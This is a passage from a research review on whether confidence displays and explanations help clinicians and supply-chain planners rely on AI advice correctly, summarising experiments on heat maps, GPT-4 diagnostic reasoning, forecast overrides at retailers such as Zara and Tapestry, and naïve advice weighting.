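Older experiments on everyday forecasts were more encouraging. In 2018, Fernandes and colleagues paid people according to how well they decided when to catch a bus. People who saw a quantile dot plot of 50 possible arrival times earned 97% of what the best possible choices would have earned, about five percentage points more than people who were shown no uncertainty. Written statements of the uncertainty worked less well.

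In 2012, Joslyn and LeClerc asked people to play the manager of a road maintenance company, who could pay to salt the roads or risk a penalty if the roads froze. Those who saw how uncertain the overnight temperature was made better decisions than those who saw only the forecast temperature, and they trusted the forecast more. Advice on whether to salt didn't improve decisions by itself, but people did best when they saw both the advice and the uncertainty.

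The probability of frost was the information these people needed, and they could weigh it against the cost of salt and the size of the penalty without having to know better than the forecast. Zhang's online workers had a harder task, because seeing from a low confidence figure that the AI might be wrong could help them only if their own answer was more likely to be right. The ward managers were somewhere in between. They could have taken a wide band as a reason to schedule a spare nurse, but the prototype didn't show the cost of a spare nurse or of being short of one.

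A stock planner who knows the cost of a missed sale and of a leftover unit is in much the same position as the road manager, and so is a physician who has a calibrated risk estimate and a treatment threshold. For them, a good display of probability should be worth including. A radiologist judging whether the AI has misread an image is closer to Zhang's workers, and will benefit from the confidence figure mainly when they can detect something the AI can't.

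## Do explanations help clinicians rely on AI correctly?

A low confidence figure can warn a physician that a diagnosis may be wrong, but an explanation might also show what is wrong with it. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at test results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause.

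Each clinician judged two cases alone and six with an AI's estimates. A standard model supplied the estimates for three of the six, and models that the researchers had deliberately biased supplied the other three. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the AI most. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time. The AI changed this by the following number of percentage points:

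| | Without heat map | With heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased models, and this could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so heat maps could still recover more than half of the loss.

This result is discouraging because the heat maps did reveal the bias. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of the models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Rudin's example of a network that relied on the word "portable" suggested that a faithful explanation would at least warn the radiologist. These heat maps gave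 such a warning, but most clinicians who needed it seem not to have used it.

To benefit from such a heat map, a clinician has to notice that the colours are in the wrong place, realise that this makes the estimate unreliable, and ignore a number they have already seen. The bones mattered because they indicate age, but the map doesn't show this. A sentence such as "This estimate is based mainly on the patient's age" might have worked better, but the experiment didn't include one. The clinicians also saw only three cases with a biased model, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

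### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each (2,020 assessments in total). Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons.

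| Format | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnoses with wrong reasons that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | +5.0 points | 75% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | +2.5 points | 65% (first on the list) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | +12.2 points | 80% | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step reasons significantly improved radiologists' accuracy over working without AI. Accuracy was also 7.2 points higher with these reasons than with the short answer (confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But some of this advantage comes from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its steps, in 80% of cases rather than 75%, which is one more case in 20. That extra correct answer would raise radiologists' accuracy by 4.5 points if 90% of them followed it and none would have found the diagnosis otherwise. The true contribution is probably smaller, since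 some radiologists would have got the case right anyway.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the step-by-step group still did significantly better than the short-answer group. When they looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all formats, the reasons no longer had a significant effect. Accuracy in those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasons, 89.6% with the short answer and 95.8% with the ranked list. This comparison leaves out many of the cases where advice could make the most difference. The reasons probably helped, but by less than 7.2 points.

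How the step-by-step reasons helped is less clear. The paper concludes that reasons help physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors. Radiologists did follow wrong diagnoses less often with step-by-step reasons than with the ranked list, but about as often as with the short answer. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were right, they also followed these last two formats about equally often (90.8% and 90.1%). The largest difference was for right diagnoses with a faulty explanation, which radiologists followed in 94.0% of cases with step-by-step reasons and 81.2% with the short answer. If radiologists had been checking the reasons closely, faulty ones should have made them more hesitant. These percentages come from different and sometimes very few cases (GPT-4 was wrong on only four in the step-by-step format), so they can't establish how the reasons helped.

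The reasons may not even have been steps towards the diagnosis. In the example the paper prints, GPT-4 names the cancer in its first sentence and then lists findings that support it, so the reasons justify an answer it has already given.

The ranked list did badly even though physicians are trained to consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so radiologists stop considering diagnoses that aren't on it. The researchers think the format might still suit a more accurate LLM. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so almost anything that made the radiologists follow it more would have raised their scores.

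### Lay people, students and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, looked separately at what happens when the AI is right and when it is wrong. In their first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether skin marks were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or harmless moles. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone received the AI's answer, and some also received a heat map, similar images, or reasons written by an LLM. Accuracy changed by this many percentage points compared with working alone:

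| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence figure | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With LLM's reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. People seem to have used explanations as a reason to follow the AI rather than a way to check it. The LLM's reasons were the most persuasive, even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. When the AI was wrong, these reasons also made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely.

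The LLM rarely invented a sign that wasn't in the photograph. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the LLM pointed out that its two halves didn't match. The mole was slightly asymmetrical, and asymmetry is a real warning sign of melanoma. A dermatologist would know how much asymmetry is too much, but a lay person has no way to tell.

The second experiment gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task. They had to name up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without a list of options. Without AI, they put the right diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases, and AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was largest (25.8 points) when the AI gave a prediction without an explanation, and smallest (17.7 points) when the prediction came with an LLM's explanation.

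That difference was not significant in the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, and DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports the same two figures from the published version, again with no significant difference. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news office article, states that clinicians performed best with only a prediction. That was true in this sample, but a difference that isn't significant gives hospitals little reason to remove explanations.

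Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. But the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct diagnoses to lose. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would have followed bad advice with no change in accuracy. The result is therefore weak evidence for Xu and colleagues' view that physicians relied on their own expertise.

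To check whether the task was responsible, the researchers also gave it to 320 medical students. They called a participant "deferential" if that person answered correctly only when the AI was right, and found more deferential participants among the students than among the physicians. This is better evidence that training matters, because both groups did the same task. But a student who ignored the AI and got the difficult cases wrong would also count as deferential, so the measure partly reflects how much people knew about skin disease.

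The LLM's reasons more clearly helped physicians judge whether their own diagnoses were right. The correlation between physicians' confidence and their correctness was 0.49 with the reasons, compared with 0.08 when they worked alone, and this improvement held even when the AI was wrong. A physician who knows which diagnoses are doubtful can refer those patients to a dermatologist, so the reasons could be useful without making the physician's first answer more accurate.

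### Seeing the advice first

In both experiments, half the participants made their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. The other half saw the advice with the photograph, then reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. The order made no significant difference to final overall accuracy in either group.

But seeing the advice first tended to increase the share of deferential people. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points and was not statistically significant. Among physicians, it was largest with the LLM's reasons, at 19 points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as a weak point in the physicians' resistance to bad advice. It may be one, but the 153 physicians were divided among eight conditions, or about 19 in each, so an increase of 19 points is only three or four people.

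Spitzer and colleagues cite research that seems to favour the opposite order. Suggestions improved diagnoses when physicians received them early but hardly helped once physicians had formed a hypothesis. The two findings are compatible because early advice has more influence, which makes it more helpful when it is right and more harmful when it is wrong. A hospital would need to know how often its system is wrong before deciding which order is better.

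The two trials appeared in 2026 but used versions of GPT-4. In Spitzer's trial, radiologists saw reasons from the same LLM that had made the diagnosis. In Xu's trial, participants saw an LLM's reasons for an answer that another model had already given, and an LLM used this way will produce reasons for the answer whether or not the answer is right.

### When a true explanation supports a wrong diagnosis

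*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) found that true explanations can mislead people more than false ones. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students, who could read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists, judged 80 cases each. The AI suggested one finding per X-ray, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Each participant judged 20 cases with no explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both.

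Three radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, whether or not it was faithful to the model. Combining these ratings with whether the AI's suggestion was right gives four situations:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| More correct explanation | Convincing | Misleading |
| Less correct explanation | Confusing | Revealing |

In the convincing and revealing situations, seeing text and a heat map together raised participants' accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. A bad explanation of a wrong diagnosis was therefore useful, because it helped people notice the error. In the confusing and misleading situations, explanations tended to do harm, and heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. When the AI was wrong but its written explanation was largely correct, people were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than with no explanation.

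Averaged over all cases, these effects cancelled out and no format was significantly better than another. The formats differed mainly when the AI was wrong, where accuracy with text alone was 6.2 points lower than with heat maps and 7.3 points lower than with both. The combination probably worked better because readers could compare the finding named in the text with the area highlighted on the heat map.

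This problem may grow as LLMs improve. If a model describes X-rays correctly nearly every time, its wrong diagnoses will usually come with accurate descriptions, so clinicians will see fewer mistakes that could alert them to a wrong diagnosis. Kayser and colleagues trained a fairly small model on sentences from radiology reports, so their experiment can't show how large the effect would be with a current LLM.

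### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) ran nearly the same experiment in a factory and in medicine. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the United States, 113 radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100, and half of each group also saw a heat map.

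Heat maps helped both groups. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the images with a defect or lesion and the images without one, rose from 88.6% to 96.3% among factory workers and from 79.1% to 83.8% among radiologists. Neither group took longer. But the two groups improved in different ways:

| | Right predictions followed | Wrong predictions followed |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, score only | 93.5% | 13.6% |
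| Factory, with heat map | 98.6% | 3.1% |
| Radiologists, score only | 72.4% | 42.3% |
| Radiologists, with heat map | 82.1% | 49.2% |

The factory workers became better at telling right predictions from wrong ones, while the radiologists mostly became readier to follow the AI. The measures from signal detection theory make the contrast plain. Among factory workers, *d′* rose from about 2.6 to 4.1, and *c*, the general tendency to reject, hardly changed. Among radiologists, *d′* rose only from about 0.8 to 0.9, while *c* fell from −0.20 to −0.45. (These values come from group averages, so they are rough.)

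The paper attributes the improvement to experts both following right predictions and overruling wrong ones more often, but this is true only in the factory. The radiologists did better overall because the AI was right often enough that agreeing with it more improved their results. They found 90.4% of the lesions with or without heat maps, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The balanced accuracies imply that, on average, they wrongly reported a lesion in about 10 of the 43 clear X-rays with heat maps and about 14 without.

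The most likely reason for the difference is that factory workers could check the heat map against a picture of a faultless board. If the map highlighted a corner where a part was supposed to be missing, they could compare the board with the picture to see whether it was. A radiologist who looks at a highlighted shadow still has to decide whether it is a lesion. Spotting a missing part doesn't require expertise. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no experience of it, heat maps raised their accuracy by 6.3 points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for the factory's own staff.

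### Explanations that help some clinicians and not others

Average performance can improve even when some people get worse. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate from ultrasound images how many days a pregnancy had lasted. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone. It fell to 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate, and to 14.3 days when they also saw which parts of earlier images the model had identified as similar. The second improvement was not statistically significant.

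Individual clinicians reacted very differently to the explanations. One clinician's rate of agreement with the model's estimates rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Some became less accurate. Nothing the researchers had recorded in advance, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. The clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to be the ones who had improved. That is encouraging but is based on only ten people, and Nicolson and colleagues cite earlier research on prescribing in which clinicians' ratings of an explanation were unrelated to how much it influenced them.

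The clinicians in this study relied too little on the model. The model alone was off by only 9.4 days, so on average they would have done better to copy its estimates. They don't normally judge the length of a pregnancy by eye, so it is harder to say how they would treat advice about their usual work.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports a similar spread in a larger group. Seventy-six dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations added, a significant improvement. Thirty-four did better with explanations, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. A person's score on a limited set of images would vary even if explanations had no effect, so some of that spread must be luck, and the explanations didn't necessarily mislead the clinicians who did worse.

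### Trust rises more easily than accuracy

Explanations tend to be rated more favourably in studies that ask clinicians for their opinions than in studies that measure their decisions. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, a systematic review, covers seven studies of medical imaging. Four linked explanations to higher trust, two found little or no effect, and one was inconclusive. In one study, about 70% of pathologists agreed that explanations had increased their trust. These findings do not show whether clinicians trusted the right outputs.

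Better evidence on decisions is scarce. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 imaging studies they reviewed as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with an accuracy of 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heat maps. Only the improvement from the predictions was significant. Another of the eight was a survey of 97 clinicians, who rated heat maps highly for trust and clarity, but it couldn't measure how they would have used the maps.

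Trust and performance can even move in opposite directions. Kayser's participants liked written explanations best and heat maps least, although written explanations made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. They also estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, even though the same classifier made the predictions for both. Nicolson's sonographers became slightly more confident in their estimates once they saw explanations, but didn't trust the model more. By the end of the study, they were less comfortable with the idea of using such a model at work than at the start.

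Explanations that resemble dermatologists' own reasoning seem to increase their trust in AI. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that trust in the system and confidence in the diagnosis both rose.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the favourable studies never tested wrong advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* gave physicians only accurate diagnoses, with or without marks on the X-ray to show where the problem was. The marks helped physicians who weren't specialists in reading X-rays, but specialists didn't improve significantly. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* also used only correct advice, and lists this as a limitation. When the advice is always right, anything that makes people follow it will raise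 accuracy, including a persuasive explanation that would do harm when the advice is wrong.

When studies do include wrong advice, the average depends on how much of it there is. For Xu's lay people, an LLM's reasons added 4.8 points to the benefit of right advice and 6.5 points to the harm of wrong advice, compared with the AI's answer alone. If the AI is right with probability *p*, the reasons improve accuracy on average when 4.8*p* is greater than 6.5(1 − *p*), which means when:

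$$p>\frac{6.5}{4.8+6.5}\approx 58\%$$

Xu's AI was right 83% of the time, so showing its reasons added more right answers than mistakes. If each added mistake does twice as much harm as each added right answer does good, the AI has to be right at least 73% of the time for the reasons to help overall. This calculation assumes that people would react to the reasons in the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, and nobody has tested that. It also shows why a biased model is so dangerous, since its accuracy for the patients it is biased against may be far below the average that the hospital saw when it bought the system.

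Being able to check the explanation seems to matter most. Factory workers could compare the highlighted spot with a faultless board, and they caught more of the AI's errors. Kayser's participants did best when text and heat map together showed them what to look for and where. The lay people in Xu's experiment could see the mole but couldn't judge whether its shape was abnormal, so they had to take the LLM's reasons on trust too.

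Expertise helps people check AI recommendations, but it isn't enough. The radiologists in Senoner's experiment had 13.5 years of experience on average and still followed about half of the wrong predictions when they saw heat maps. This suggests that an explanation isn't safe just because only physicians will see it. An explanation that points to a laboratory value in the patient's record, or to a fracture line that is obvious once pointed out, is probably safer than one that confidently describes a faint shadow.

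A hospital could test whether explanations help its own staff by giving them old cases with known outcomes, including some the AI got wrong, and showing explanations to only half of the staff. It could then compare how often each half follows the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong.

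## Do explanations help planners rely on AI correctly?

Planners can't check a sales forecast until the sales come in, whereas a factory worker can check a heat map against a faultless circuit board. But planners may have information that the system lacks, such as a supplier's plans or the date of a street festival. Calibrated reliance in logistics therefore depends largely on whether planners override the system when they have such information and accept its recommendations when they don't.

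### When overriding pays

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, measured how overriding a tool's recommendations affected profit at a US car parts retailer. The tool flagged slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of its choices. In an experiment covering more than 30,000 products, the company followed the buyers' overrides in some stores for 12 months and ignored them in others, which the researchers picked at random.

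The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They raised it by more than 23% for products new to the market, but the buyers lost money on mature and declining products, which made up the vast majority. A company that looked only at the average might have banned overrides and lost the gain on new products.

George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) explains why new parts were different. While a car is under warranty, dealers buy parts for repairs directly from the manufacturer, so the retailer has no sales history for the tool to use. But the buyers talk to the same manufacturers all the time and hear which parts are in demand. For a brake pad that has been sold for ten years, the tool has plenty of data and the buyer has little to add.

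Merchants did better in a later experiment at a spare-parts chain, where they could change the demand forecast but not the stock level that an algorithm calculated from it. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025) report that profits were 4.92% higher than with full automation. One possible reason is that the merchants contributed what they knew about demand and left the calculation to the algorithm. The two experiments concerned different decisions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

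The merchants' changes improved some forecasts far more than others. In their appendix, Kesavan and colleagues give the average squared error of the forecasts:

| Products | Algorithm alone | With merchants' changes |
|---|---|---|
| New | 5.98 | 2.35 |
| Established | 2.26 | 2.25 |
| High-margin | 2.55 | 1.81 |
| Low-margin | 2.18 | 2.69 |

The differences for established and low-margin products were not statistically significant. About 97% of the extra profit came from the 20% of products with the highest margins, and the changes reduced profit for some low-margin products.

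The appendix also works out when changing a forecast helps. Let ε be the algorithm's error (forecast minus demand) and η the merchant's change. The variance of the new error is:

$$\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon+\eta)=\operatorname{var}(\varepsilon)+\operatorname{var}(\eta)+2\operatorname{cov}(\varepsilon,\eta)$$

Every change a merchant makes to a forecast adds some noise, var(η). The errors become less variable only if merchants lower forecasts that are too high and raise ones that are too low often enough to outweigh that noise. This requires the covariance between the original errors and the changes, cov(ε, η), to be below −½ var(η). Here var(η) was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the changes reduced the variance of the errors by about 1,770. A merchant with some real information can still make forecasts worse by also changing the ones they know nothing special about.

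These merchants changed the forecasts for 82% of established high-margin products and 79% of established low-margin ones. They made somewhat larger changes to the high-margin products, but they weren't intervening only where they had something to add.

### Overrides that nobody needed to make

Other studies also find that planners intervene very often. The Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab (2022) describes store managers who delayed orders the system recommended, rushed to place orders it didn't recommend, and inflated the quantities. The supermarket managers in *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* brought orders forward. That override may be sensible if it lets staff unpack the goods on a quiet day, since the software may not account for the cost of their time.

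In *Trust in AI Recommendations in Supply Chain Planning*, Spiliotopoulou, van Jaarsveld and Tan studied overrides in a laboratory game where the players had no private information to justify them. In each round, students decided how many components to buy and how many smartphones and computers to assemble. An AI tool proposed a complete plan to 116 of the 150 students, without giving reasons. They changed the plan in half of the rounds, and only 13 never changed it. They scored lower the further they moved from it.

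Students with the AI tool averaged 26.2 points in the second game, compared with 24.8 for those without it, but this advantage almost disappeared in the third game, when the averages were 25.6 and 25.5. The researchers had not yet adjusted the scores for luck in demand, so these comparisons are rough.

How planners adjust forecasts also depends on what kind of system they think produced them. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports two laboratory experiments and an analysis of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. People generally lowered forecasts that were too high and raised those that were too low. But they made larger changes after errors by a system called AI than after the same errors by a traditional model. The researchers think this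 is because people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails.

That reaction has little to do with private information, and explaining the forecast might not prevent it. Encouragingly, planners made smaller changes as the system improved, so they noticed its accuracy. The retailer changed its forecasting method and the name at the same time, so the laboratory experiments are better evidence that the name matters.

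### The algorithm that allocators could follow

Allocators at Tapestry, the fashion company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, overruled a traceable algorithm more often than an opaque one when deciding how much stock to send to each store. The traceable algorithm was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. The opaque one was a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. Each algorithm made recommendations for half of the decisions.

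Brown reports in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* that overruling the simple model led to more frequent stockouts, fewer sales and less revenue when the two models performed about equally well.

*Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) uses 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made allocation decisions, to explain why allocators did it anyway. When a recommendation surprised allocators, they looked for the cause in the formula and often made up a story about what had gone wrong. DeStefano and colleagues call this overconfident troubleshooting, in which people reject an interpretable algorithm's recommendation because they overestimate their understanding of a complex process.

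Suppose a store sold 30 handbags three weeks ago, 20 two weeks ago and 10 last week, and the formula weights those weeks at 20%, 30% and 50%. It forecasts sales of 6 + 6 + 5 = 17. An allocator notices that the high sales three weeks ago raise the forecast, decides that the handbag is going out of fashion, and sends 8. If sales fell only because it rained, the store will run out. With the machine-learning model, the allocator would have seen a number and no obvious flaw to correct.

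The two models differed in more than whether people could follow them, so the experiment can't establish that companies should hide how their algorithms work. The three-week average left out promotions. An allocator who knew that last week's sales came from a promotion that had just ended had a good reason to overrule it, and less reason to overrule a model that took promotions into account. Some of the difference in acceptance may therefore have been calibrated reliance, even if the models were equally accurate on average, because they could have gone wrong in different weeks. The lost sales suggest that many of the overrides were mistakes, but we can't tell from them which ones.

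The allocators also knew that colleagues had helped develop and test the machine-learning model, which the researchers call "social proofing". They attribute the higher acceptance to this involvement combined with a model whose reasoning nobody could inspect for faults. An interpretable model might have done just as well if respected colleagues had helped build it.

### Algorithms that seem too simple

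A cleaner test gives everyone the same recommendation and varies only what they learn about its source. *The Risk of Algorithm Transparency*, by Haubitz, Lehmann and colleagues, reports laboratory experiments that did this. The advice came from algorithms of different complexity, and some participants learned more than others about how the algorithm worked.

The effect of this transparency depended on whether people thought the algorithm was complex enough for the task. Those who found it too simple used its advice much less. The researchers describe a plateau, in which people use advice more as the algorithm seems more adequate, but further complexity makes little difference once it seems complex enough. People judged the algorithm against their own idea of a suitable one, and this mattered rather than its actual complexity.

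This may partly explain what happened at Tapestry, where experienced allocators could easily have seen an average of three numbers as crude. It also complicates Rudin's proposal to use interpretable models wherever they perform as well as black boxes, since a simple model may be just as accurate but lose much of its value if planners don't take it seriously. A company that introduces one probably has to show planners both how it works and how well it performs. However, the experiments measured how much people used the advice, not whether they became better at choosing when to use it.

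### What Zara's managers were trying to do

Some overrides happen because the planner and the system have different goals. During Zara's clearance sales, one manager for each country sets prices every week, with recommendations from a system that maximises revenue. When Zara tested the system in two countries in 2008, clearance revenue rose by 5.8%. But *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) reports that in the winter 2010 sales, managers for countries where Zara owns the stores followed 61.0% of the recommendations, and managers of franchises, who were free not to use the system, followed 46.4%.

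Before they had the system, managers marked a product down when they expected some of it to be left unsold at the end of the sale, which can lose money. Suppose a store has 100 shirts and can sell 60 of them at €20 or all 100 at €10. A manager who wants to clear the stock would cut the price to €10 and bring in €1,000. The system would keep the price at €20, which brings in €1,200 but leaves 40 shirts unsold.

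The managers seem to have kept their old rule. The system's median recommended price cut for a week was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%. Managers were more likely to override the recommendation when a product would take longer to sell out. In countries with Zara's own stores, they also overrode more when they had more prices to set, perhaps because they were merging price groups to save work. Franchise managers overrode slightly less when they had more to do, though this result was weak.

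Zara tried to shift attention to revenue in two steps. In summer 2011, it began to display the figure the system was maximising, revenue from the sale so far as a percentage of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This did not significantly change how often franchise managers followed the recommendations. In summer 2012, it added each manager's own figure for the same product group and week in the previous year. Franchise managers' adherence then rose by about 9.5 percentage points from the 46.4% baseline, compared with managers of Zara's own stores.

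A manager can't tell whether "45" is good without a comparison, such as last year's 40. Showing both numbers makes the system's goal easier to understand, though it doesn't explain how the system chose a price.

The evidence for this effect is decent but not conclusive. Zara changed the screen for every country at once, so there was no untouched comparison group. Managers of its own stores had asked for the changes and may have benefited too, in which case the 9.5-point estimate is too low. The franchise managers who had followed the fewest recommendations improved most, by 15.3 points, while those who had followed the most dropped by 4.7. Chance would produce some of this pattern, because unusually low and high figures tend to move back towards the average.

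The study also doesn't show whether managers began to accept the right recommendations or just more recommendations overall. The 2008 test suggests that following the system more often should raise revenue on average, but a manager who knows about a local holiday should still override it. The revenue figure was higher overall in winter 2013 than in winter 2010, but Zara disguised the exact values and other things changed in the three years between the two sales, so nobody can say how much revenue the reference point added.

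### Splitting the difference

Planners with useful information often use it badly. In Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (2025), people in an online experiment predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using much the same weights whether or not they had information the algorithm lacked. This habit, which the paper calls naïve advice weighting, raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

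Suppose a planner always goes halfway. For both of the following products, the planner's own forecast is 140 and the algorithm's is 100:

| Product | Why the planner thinks 140 | Final forecast | Actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | A hunch | 120 | 100 |
| Charcoal | A street festival that will sell 40 extra bags | 120 | 140 |

Each final forecast is off by 20, for a total error of 40. A different constant weight wouldn't reduce the total. If the planner gives their own forecast a weight of *w*, the errors are 40*w* for shampoo and 40(1 − *w*) for charcoal, which always add up to 40. To get both right, the planner has to follow the algorithm completely for shampoo and ignore it for charcoal.

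The average weight of advice can be the same for both approaches. A planner who moves halfway toward the algorithm's recommendation twice averages 0.5, as does one who follows it completely once and ignores it once.

Now suppose the screen also says, "This forecast uses past sales, prices and the weather." The planner can see that the festival isn't included and add the 40 bags in full. The planner has nothing to add for shampoo. The list also helps the planner avoid double counting. If it included local events, the forecast might already contain the 40 extra bags, and adding them again would make the order too large.

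In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues told people which inputs the algorithm used. This cut prediction error by 25%, and it worked even when the algorithm was a black box. In a third experiment, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to adjust the algorithm's forecast only for their private information, which cut error by 34%. In the example, the planner would start from 100 and adjust only for the festival, without making a separate forecast first.

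### Knowing what the system has not seen

These results suggest that planners gain more from knowing what information a system lacks than from seeing how it works. The car-parts study fits this idea, since buyers' overrides made money where the tool had no sales history. The idea may also explain why the short reasons in the nurse-scheduling study didn't change how many suggestions people accepted. Like OptiGuide's cost comparisons, those reasons covered only information the software had already used.

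Tapestry is a harder case because the description of its model, "a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales", is also a complete list of the model's inputs. The allocators knew what information the model lacked, and they still overruled it too often. A missing input is a reason to change a forecast only when the planner knows something about it that affects that forecast. For example, it doesn't matter that the formula leaves out holidays if the week has none.

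A list of inputs also doesn't tell the planner how much to adjust for missing information. Someone who knows about the festival may add 40 bags or 200. Nor does the list show how much each input affects the forecast, which may include the weather but hardly respond to a heatwave. For these reasons, the 25% improvement is probably easier to achieve in an experiment than in a company whose system has dozens of inputs. A message about the specific forecast, such as "no sales history for this product" or "local events not included", might be easier to use than a full list, but this experiment didn't test one.

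McKinley's colleague John Aloysius gives companies much the same advice. He says planners should adjust the forecast when they know about a special event that the system doesn't cover, such as a strike at a supplier or a competitor running short of stock, and otherwise leave it alone.

### Teaching forecasters how the model works

Explaining how a model works may still help when people are also shown evidence of their own mistakes. Legerstee and Franses (2011), in *Do experts’ SKU forecasts improve after feedback?*, followed 21 forecasters at a pharmaceutical company, each in a different country. Every month, the forecasters received sales forecasts from a statistical program and could change them. Part of their bonus depended on accuracy. In the year before their training, they left fewer than 0.3% of the forecasts unchanged and raised 57%.

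In September 2007, the company brought the forecasters to its headquarters, explained the program, and showed them how they usually changed its forecasts and how accurate they had been. Over the next three months, the forecasters made smaller changes relative to the size of the forecasts, and raised 54% of them. Their average error was still higher than the program's, but the gap fell from 1.8% of sales to 0.2%.

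Legerstee and Franses's conclusion that accuracy improved substantially seems a bit strong. The fall from 1.8% to 0.2% was not statistically significant, and a second measure, in units sold, narrowly missed significance. The forecasters still changed more than 98% of the forecasts. They caught up with the program mainly by staying closer to its forecasts, so on this measure the company would have done about as well with the program alone.

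Every group received the training, and the explanation came with two kinds of feedback. The accuracy figures may have produced most of the effect. *Can Providing Algorithmic Performance Information Facilitate Humans’ Inventory Ordering Behaviors?*, for instance, reports that information about an algorithm's performance benefits low-performing managers most.

### What stores and software vendors report

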